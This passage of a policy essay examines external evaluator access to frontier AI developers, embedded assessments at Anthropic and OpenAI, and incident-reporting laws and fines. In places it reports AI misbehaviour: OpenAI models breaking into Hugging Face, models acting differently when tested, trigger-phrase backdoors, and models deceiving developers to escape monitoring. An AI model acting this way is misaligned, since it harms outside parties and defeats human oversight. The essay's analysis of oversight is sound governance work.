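The status field, which marks a report as preliminary or final, would let developers publish quickly without claiming to be certain. This would have suited Anthropic's July incidents well, with a preliminary report within days and a final one after outside investigators had finished. Some AI laws now set deadlines for the initial report.

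The search field would help outsiders distinguish a developer that had scanned hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no incidents from one that had never searched. Companies could fill in this field every quarter, even with no incident to report, and an auditor could repeat part of the search.

Company lawyers would probably object most to the fields on causes and earlier warnings, since both could help someone sue. The aviation waiver suggests a compromise. A regulator that can fine developers could waive the fine for an accidental lapse that a company reported within ten days of discovering it. Victims could still claim damages, and a company that reported the lapse only after a journalist asked about it would get no waiver.

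## How much access do outside researchers get to models and internal records?

Even a thorough incident report contains only what the developer found and chose to write down. To check it, outsiders have to examine the model and the company's records. Until recently, they could usually do no more than send prompts to an unreleased model for a few days or weeks. By October 2026, six people from METR had company laptops and desks at Anthropic, and in November OpenAI agreed to let in staff from four organisations.

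A few trusted groups therefore see much more than they did a year ago. But OpenAI's agreements give less access than its chief executive promised, both companies can still remove evidence from what evaluators publish, and most academics can test only the public product.

### Three levels of access

In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues tried to specify what "appropriate" access means in the EU's Code of Practice. They proposed three levels, each combining access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

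| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | Working days | What they could find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts before release, read the raw reasoning, switch off filters and use versions that don't refuse | The model's standing instructions and tools, sensitive topics in its training data, basic statements about internal tests | At least 20 | Obvious dangers, and whether the model can't do a task or won't |
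| AL2 | Also retrain it on their own examples and see how likely it is to give a particular answer | How the company ran its own tests, in detail | At least 20 | Abilities that ordinary prompts miss, and weak spots in the filters |
| AL3 | Also inspect and change the calculations inside the model | Full test reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 | Behaviour that the model hides, and whether the company's own results hold up |

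AL2 is more informative than AL1 because the evaluator can look up how likely the model is to give a particular answer. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts, so that about 1,000 of every million users who asked the same question would get it. At AL1, an evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer, and would need roughly 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

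Charnock's team thought developers could offer AL2 straight away, because it was unlikely to create significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards could probably deal with any that remained. But evaluators often got less time than even AL1 requires. Outside testers had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, and METR had ten working days with Mythos 5.1. As of January, no outside evaluator had tried the deepest kind of access on a model with private weights.

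### Why sending prompts isn't enough

Casper and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that evaluators who can only send prompts will miss serious problems, because they cannot try every possible prompt. If someone had trained a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, an evaluator could test it for months without using that phrase.

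An evaluator who can see a model's internal calculations can work out which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a forbidden answer. Retraining the model on a small set of examples can also bring back a skill that safety training only suppressed. Casper's team also wanted auditors to see documents, code and the company's own test results, because those can point them to problems they wouldn't have thought to look for.

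Evaluators with deeper access still need ordinary testing. A model they have retrained is no longer the one customers use, so testing it mainly shows what someone able to modify the model could do with it. A model's internal calculations can also be hard to interpret.

### Protecting both sides' secrets

Developers have good reason to be careful about deeper access. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who can see the probabilities of a model's answers may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design. Evaluators can also become targets for hackers. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

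One solution is to keep the model on the developer's servers and let evaluators run their tests there. This protects the weights but exposes the test questions to the developer, which could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and make the test useless.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call this the problem of mutual privacy in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. They argue that existing arrangements do particularly little to protect evaluators, and they explore cryptography and special hardware as remedies. In a secure enclave, for example, a sealed part of a computer runs the model and the test together and releases only the result that both sides agreed to share.

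These tools aren't ready for routine use on the largest models. Charnock and colleagues say the tools need to handle large computations more efficiently, and that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. Having evaluators work in the developer's office is easier, but it mostly protects the developer. Evaluators who use company equipment may find it harder to keep their tests secret.

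### Four companies open their files

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said that assessors of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the final release candidates. It named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and the American and British government institutes. Assessors needed OpenAI's approval for what they published, so early access did not give them the right to warn the public on their own.

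Testing a model shortly before release can also be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models that only staff use, and these risks depend on how well the company monitors those models. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

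METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, was an early attempt to examine companies as well as models. It covered 16 February to 16 March. METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, and each company decided which of its private information METR could publish. METR then wrote the public report and showed the companies a draft a week before publication, but they had no right to approve it. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish its evaluation.

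The companies could still shape the report by redacting or anonymising any private information about themselves. METR told readers only about redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its overall assessment.

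METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This may have helped persuade four rivals to take part, but a regulator or customer could not find out from the report which company had the weakest monitoring.

### METR inside Anthropic

An evaluator embedded at an AI developer can follow up on unexpected findings without negotiating a new agreement each time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents.

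In the summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not run the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. The material was so extensive that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. One employee from each organization later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system.

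In September, Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. The company announced its first partner on 18 September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would test models and their safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

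The arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is more specific. The Ukrainian article *Anthropic Allows Independent Researchers to Look "Under the Hood"* (Sizov, 2026) describes the terms. Six METR researchers get roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks. Anthropic cannot block publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about its models' design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

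Anthropic compares this to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. But bank examiners work for an authority that can order changes, while METR has to rely on persuasion and publicity.

METR's November assessment is the best evidence so far of what the public gets from this kind of access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and how employees used AI.

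For that assessment, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. That rule is much broader than the October categories and helps explain how Anthropic could remove most of METR's strongest evidence. The work began two months before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, so older terms may have applied. METR's next reports should show whether the narrower categories leave readers with more evidence, though the category "information about model design" could still cover a lot.

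METR could tell readers when redactions affected its findings, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Much of the hidden evidence could also support more than one interpretation. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up was closer to 1.3x or 3x than to its estimate of 2x, and another expert who saw the same evidence might have leaned towards one end of that range.

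### What OpenAI promised and what it signed

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later the company published the areas it wanted outsiders to test and the principles they should follow. The principles included giving OpenAI time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

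OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will study whether models secretly undermine their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar problems. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will monitor and help debug training.

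The terms for Apollo and Transluce are much tighter than those for METR at Anthropic:

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models and training checkpoints, with related data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected internal tests, transcripts and safety documents |
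| Conversations with staff | Staff encouraged to share as with colleagues | Approved staff; others only after involving OpenAI | The published terms do not mention interviews |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Models, safety practices and incidents | Four questions about models undermining control | Tests of alignment after the main stage of training |
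| Publication | METR's own assessments, with no veto | Two public reports | One public report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Apollo also faces an unusual rule about what employees tell it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an employee said that a monitor had been off for a month, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

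This rule has some merit, since employees can be mistaken and a casual remark is weak evidence. But asking OpenAI for confirmation could reveal what an employee said, and perhaps who said it. An employee who knows this may say less, particularly about colleagues' mistakes.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce can study at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but it cannot publish the results. It will give its full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside OpenAI's management will see the findings.

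Transluce will also publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. If every embedded evaluator did this, outsiders could calculate the share of requests each developer granted. That would be a much better measure of actual sharing than the number of agreements the developer had signed, although evaluators might stop asking for things they expected the developer to refuse.

Goodfire may get some of the deepest technical access, because it analyses the calculations inside models. But its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

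### Critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, which is hard when outsiders are limited to a list of approved contacts.

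Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it does not meet Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the stronger September pledge. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced the work enthusiastically and stressed Apollo's right to explain the work's limits, but Apollo has since complained too. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

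If Apollo sees only part of how OpenAI trained one of its models, it can't say much about whether the company's models undermine control in general. Finding no sign of a problem would be reassuring only about the part it saw.

OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

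OpenAI has a point about the depth of access. METR can set its own priorities within the training run and test versions of the model from different stages, which few outsiders have been able to do. Starting with a pilot is also reasonable, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027. But the lack of an industry standard does not explain why the pilot falls short of the standard Altman set in September.

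Charnock and Williams's team suggest a more demanding standard, under which evaluators would get any information they asked for unless the developer gave a specific reason for refusing. Evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. Anthropic's October terms are closer to this standard than OpenAI's.

### The dismissed researchers

Between Altman's promise and the November agreements, OpenAI faced a public dispute over what its staff could tell outsiders. On 1 October *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) links the researchers to the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

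The researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, published an open letter on 8 October. They denied mishandling sensitive information and warned that the firings were having a chilling effect on safety work, saying former colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier (TechCrunch, cited in Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026). They also said that their outside work followed company policy and that they feared OpenAI could use the firings as a pretext for not embedding auditors (ClawBeat, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers hit back*, 2026).

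OpenAI replied the next day that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust". It said it had investigated them and had not fired them for raising safety concerns. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the researchers accused the company of firing them for warning about the dangers of AI.

The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. A developer must be able to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, and embedding evaluators would be impossible if nobody kept confidences. But if the researchers did only what their jobs required, other employees have good reason to be careful around outsiders. An independent reviewer who could read the investigation file and the policies in force at the time could help resolve this without publishing the confidential material.

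OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors about five weeks after the letter, so the firings did not end its plans to embed evaluators. The firings could still make those evaluators less effective, because evaluators who are allowed to interview employees will learn little if the employees worry that an honest answer could get them fired.

### Who gets left out?

When a developer chooses its evaluators, it can avoid its harshest critics without publicly refusing anyone. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff and sets the scope of each project. Even if every evaluator is honest and independent, the group can still lean towards people the company finds easy to work with.

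The selection also affects which harms get examined. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Researchers studying how chatbots affect children or people in a mental health crisis may need internal records just as much. Transluce does research on child safety, but its pilot at OpenAI covers other problems.

University researchers face practical obstacles as well. A lecturer may be unable to spend months in a company's office, and a doctoral student takes a serious risk by basing a thesis on evidence that the company could redact. Some embedded evaluators may also be barred from working for a competitor for a period after the project. Specialist organisations can meet these conditions more easily, so the same few keep appearing. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which gives it a valuable basis for comparison but also makes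 the public depend heavily on one organisation's judgement.

Developers need to vet people who will see their secrets, and access is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to look for. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and should not own shares in the company they assess. It has begun talks with Hugging Face, which has good reason to ask hard questions because another developer's models recently harmed it.

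An outside body, rather than the developer, could check evaluators' security and expertise and choose among the qualified applicants, much as Yale decides who may use Johnson & Johnson's trial data. The developer could object to a particular person for a specific reason, such as a job offer from a rival, but could no longer exclude people simply because it expected an unfavourable report.

### Testing without an invitation

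Most researchers never get internal access to a developer. Some apply to researcher access programmes, which typically give them free credit to use models already on the market. OpenAI's programme has offered up to $1,000 of credit, and Anthropic has a similar programme for people working on AI safety. These programmes make research cheaper for people with small budgets, but they provide less access than AL1. Charnock and colleagues note that safeguards on a public model can hide what it can do.

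Researchers who test models for dangerous behaviour may break a company's terms of service. For example, they have to ask a chatbot how to make a weapon to find out whether it will explain. The company may mistake this for a real attempt to make one, and the researcher may lose their account during the study.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers make two promises to people who test their models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws. The legal promise is not to sue them. The technical promise is not to suspend their accounts for the testing, and to provide a fair way to appeal if that happens anyway. Universities or other trusted bodies could help decide who qualifies, so that developers would not pick their own evaluators.

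One objection is that criminals would pretend to be researchers. A company could require researchers to register each project in advance or to have a university vouch for them. It could also refuse protection to anyone who caused real harm, stole users' data or published instructions for an attack. Some criminals might still get through, but they can already open ordinary accounts, and registering would leave a record of who they were.

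A safe harbour, in which a developer promises not to sue researchers, would not prevent legal action by prosecutors or by other companies whose systems the researchers disturb. Researchers would also be relying on the developer to keep its word, unless the promise was part of a binding contract.

It also wouldn't give researchers any new access, because they would still be testing the public product. Researchers who download a model with public weights can study it more closely than most invited evaluators can study Claude or GPT, but they still can't see the company's internal records.

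## What do AI laws require developers to share, and are the penalties large enough?

Developers have to follow laws, whereas they can withdraw a safe harbour or an access agreement at any time. The European Union and California already require the largest AI developers to report serious incidents to a government office, and California also makes them publish their safety plans. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. None of these laws gives an independent researcher the right to read a test transcript or try an unreleased model.

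The state fines are also far too small to deter a company with $100 billion in annual revenue. The EU can fine such a company $3 billion, but it gained that power only in August 2026. Even a fine that large deters little if regulators rarely discover breaches.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice details how companies can do this. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the Act, but these would mainly delay separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring.

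California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act is similar. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, reports that the governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

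| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must publish | A summary of the training data; under the Code, summaries of the safety framework and model reports where needed to manage risk | A safety framework and a report with each new model | Much the same as in California |
| Goes only to an authority | Technical documents on request; under the Code, the full framework, model reports and incident reports | Incident reports; a summary every three months of risks from internal use | Incident reports |
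| Deadline for incidents | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Outside evaluators | Required under the Code, with exceptions | Not required, but the company must say how far it used them | Not required |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
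| Researchers' right of access | None; signatories promise access to evaluators they select | None | None |

The Code requires much more than the state laws. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on a new model by the model's release, with a short extension in some cases. The report covers the tests, the remaining risks and why the company considers those risks acceptable. Of the requirements in these laws, this one is closest to the deposit rules that worked for journals, but the public gets at most a summary.

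Signatories also agree to use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they searched and found no one qualified. After release, they must give some outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to sue these evaluators or block their accounts for good-faith testing, which covers much of Longpre's safe harbour proposal. But each company writes its own selection criteria, and an evaluator it rejects has no right to appeal to the AI Office.

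Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused in July 2025, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it must show in some other way that it complies, and it can expect more questions from the AI Office. The Code's specific deadlines and its promise not to retaliate against evaluators don't bind a company that hasn't signed.

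Illinois went further than the other two states. In July 2026, its governor signed a law that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, making Illinois the first state to do so, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the audits don't become compulsory until January 2028. An auditor could discover that a company never wrote a required incident report, which nobody could learn from the company's website.

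A researcher who notices that a developer hasn't published a required document can't sue to get it. Only California's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that the Illinois and New York laws expressly rule out private lawsuits, while California lets employees sue if their employer punishes them for reporting a danger. The researcher's main option is therefore to complain to an official, who may not act.

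### An incident that was too small to report

SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline did not apply to the best-known AI incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

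Before passing the bill, legislators limited some types of reportable incident to those that "actually result in harm" and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The narrower definition spares the state many trivial reports, but it also leaves out near misses, which aviation learns from to prevent fatal accidents.

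New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours may not help much with this, because the final RAISE Act adopted some of California's key definitions and so may exclude the same incidents. The EU Code is more promising because it gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack. But a company could still argue that the EU AI Act did not cover a research model it never intended to sell in Europe.

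SB 53 also keeps the reports it does require away from researchers, because the California Legislature exempted incident reports and assessments of internal use from the state's public records law. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary of incidents each year. Because the law covers only a few companies, hiding their names may mean leaving out so much detail that readers learn little from the summary.

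Even OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it a month after acknowledging the Hugging Face break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls on California to make sure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. It describes SB 53 as a first step, meant to produce evidence on which legislators can base later rules. The law can't do that well if a break-in like this one never enters the state's records.

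### Enforcement so far

In August 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and his office subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A subpoena can compel a company to hand over evidence that it would not give an academic. Since the state had already said the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, Bonta may have to rely on another part of that law or on a different law.

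California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI broke this rule. The group says OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but did not publish them for its Astra models. If the group is right, SB 53 lets the state enforce a promise that OpenAI made voluntarily.

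But this rule also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that writes "we will publish our assessment before release" can break the law by publishing late, while one that writes "we may publish an assessment where appropriate" can hardly break it. Stelling and colleagues had already found too much of this vaguer wording in safety frameworks. To keep it from spreading, the state would have to set minimum contents for every framework.

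Bonta's office was already preparing for this work in February. It was building an AI accountability programme and investigating xAI over non-consensual sexual images, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The xAI case concerns harm to the public more than missing safety reports, but the state needs technical staff for both.

The EU's AI Office could question developers of general-purpose models from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. An investigation that began in August 2026 would have had little time to lead to a fine by December.

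### The bills in Congress

Federal law still doesn't require developers to share this material. On 29 September 2026, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, but Senator Ted Cruz objected. A single objection is enough to block a request of this kind, as Belmore (2026) explains in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

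The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set technical standards. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), developers would have had to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

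Cruz said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the growing number of different state laws. He was working on another bill with senators from both parties, but *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that morning that it was unclear whether senators could introduce one before the November elections. An earlier draft from the Senate negotiators would have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

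The most detailed proposal is in the House. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of duty:

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
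| Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimums; have a yearly audit and publish a redacted version |
| Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Also hire a government-licensed verifier, which can see unredacted records at any time |

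These terms would fix several weaknesses in the state laws. Federal minimums would make it harder to write an empty framework. The summary's definition of an incident includes "loss of control" even if nobody is hurt, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might count. The verifier would also have much better access than METR had at OpenAI, where METR could not run the model involved.

The developer would still choose and hire its verifier, and could prefer one known to be lenient. To limit this, the bill would let the government license verifiers and would require a yearly report on their independence. Independent researchers would get the redacted audit but no access of their own. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risk, so a weak final version could leave outsiders with less than they have now.

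### A legal right to data

Europe already gives researchers a right to see some companies' internal data, though not data about AI models. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher who wants to study the risks these services create, such as harm to children or to elections, can ask for unpublished data:

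1. The researcher applies to a national regulator and explains the question, the data needed and how to keep them safe.
2. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base checks the application. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who is paying and promise to publish the results free of charge.
3. The regulator has 80 working days to decide. If it approves, the regulator itself sends the platform a formal request.
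4. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets, and it has to suggest an alternative.

This procedure solves two problems that researchers have with AI developers, because the platform doesn't choose who gets access and can't refuse by ignoring an email. But the procedure is slow. Researchers could first use it on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect, and a regulator that took its full 80 days would have decided on the earliest applications in late February 2026. Few projects can have gone from application to published findings since then.

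A simpler right covers data that anyone can already see on a platform, such as public posts and the number of people who viewed them. Researchers, including those at nonprofits, can use it without a regulator approving each request. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data, using misleading blue checkmarks and keeping an inadequate library of adverts.

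The fine on X shows that a regulator will punish a company for denying researchers access. But the Commission had opened its investigation in December 2023, and an AI model can be released and retired in less time than the case took.

Extending the right in Article 40 to AI models would require new duties for developers. Researchers can't request records they don't know about, so every developer would have to give the regulator a list of its evaluations and incidents and publish as much of the list as is safe. The platform rules already require companies to publish an overview of the data they hold. Developers would also have to keep the relevant transcripts and model versions for a fixed period, so that these still exist when researchers get permission to study them.

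The right of access would have to cover models that only the developer's staff use, and offer different kinds of access for different questions. Someone checking a score may need transcripts and test settings, while someone looking for hidden behaviour may need to retrain the model. Researchers would have to do much of this work in a secure room or on the developer's servers. They would also need funding for computing power, which can cost far more than exporting a file of social media posts. A fund that all large developers paid into would let researchers without rich employers take part.

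Eighty working days is too long when an evaluator may get only ten days with a new model. The regulator could approve researchers in advance and then decide on each request within two weeks. The regulator should also decide whether a finding is too dangerous to publish. If the developer made that decision, researchers would again have to negotiate redactions.

### Is the fine bigger than the gain?

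Suppose a developer is deciding whether to hide an incident. If it cares only about money, it will hide the incident when the gain is greater than the expected penalty:

**gain from withholding > chance of punishment × fine**

To punish a developer, the regulator must discover the breach and then decide to impose a fine. If it discovers one breach in five and fines one in ten of the offenders it discovers, the chance of punishment is 2%. Regulators may not impose fines even when they know about breaches. In the US, the FDA could see which clinical trial results were missing but never fined anyone.

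A developer with revenue of $100 billion a year takes in $1 million, enough to pay a fine of that size, in just over five minutes. A fine of 3% of revenue, the EU's maximum, would be $3 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. The table shows how much each fine would deter a developer when punishment is uncertain, and includes the $10 million maximum that California considered and rejected.

| Chance of punishment | $1 million fine | $10 million fine | $3 billion fine |
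|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 million | $10 million | $3 billion |
| 10% | $100,000 | $1 million | $300 million |
| 1% | $10,000 | $100,000 | $30 million |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $10,000 | $3 million |

Suppose that disclosing the incident would cost the developer a $50 million contract. The $3 billion fine would deter it from hiding the incident if the chance of punishment were above about 1.7%. The $1 million fine would not, even if punishment were certain. A state could count several violations in one case, but it would need more than 50, all certain to be punished, for the fines to outweigh the contract.

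Deterrence therefore requires both better detection and larger fines. Raising the chance of punishment from 1% to 10% increases the expected fine by $270 million in the EU, but by only $90,000 in California. New York moved in the wrong direction. Its final amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

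The state laws are stronger than these figures suggest, because an official finding that a company hid an incident could also lead to lawsuits, frighten customers and upset investors. Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, pointed out that AI companies were heading towards "the biggest IPOs in human history". A company about to sell shares has a lot to lose from such a finding, but it also has a strong reason to keep an incident quiet until after the sale.

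The equation also assumes that executives decide only by weighing costs and benefits. Many companies obey laws because their staff think they should, or because a lawyer tells them to. Drug companies reported more trials than universities did, although neither group had ever been fined. The equation matters most when honest reporting is expensive, because companies are then most tempted to break the rule.

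Employees can help expose hidden incidents at little expense. SB 53 bans retaliation against staff who report safety risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, according to the National Law Review. Hidden incidents usually leave messages and logs that several people have seen, so a company that expects one of them to talk may decide that hiding the incident isn't worth the risk.

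### Daily fines and blocked releases

A daily fine gives a company a reason to share overdue material quickly, while a single fine stays the same even if the company never shares it. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a report 100 days late could cost a company $100 million.

The effect of a daily fine depends on when it starts. If it runs from the day the report was due, the fine for a hidden incident grows every day, which gives the company a reason to report early. If it starts only when the regulator sends a notice, as with the FDA, the company loses nothing by waiting for the notice. In both cases, once the regulator knows about the breach, the company can no longer count on escaping punishment, so it has to weigh the fine for another day against what it gains by staying silent.

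For the largest developers, even these daily fines may be too low. For a company with $100 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is about 0.4% of one day's revenue. Another of Warner's bills, the Secure A.I. Development Act, would charge at least $100,000 for each day that a model violating the bill's rules stayed on sale, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The same company could pay that daily minimum with about half a minute's revenue.

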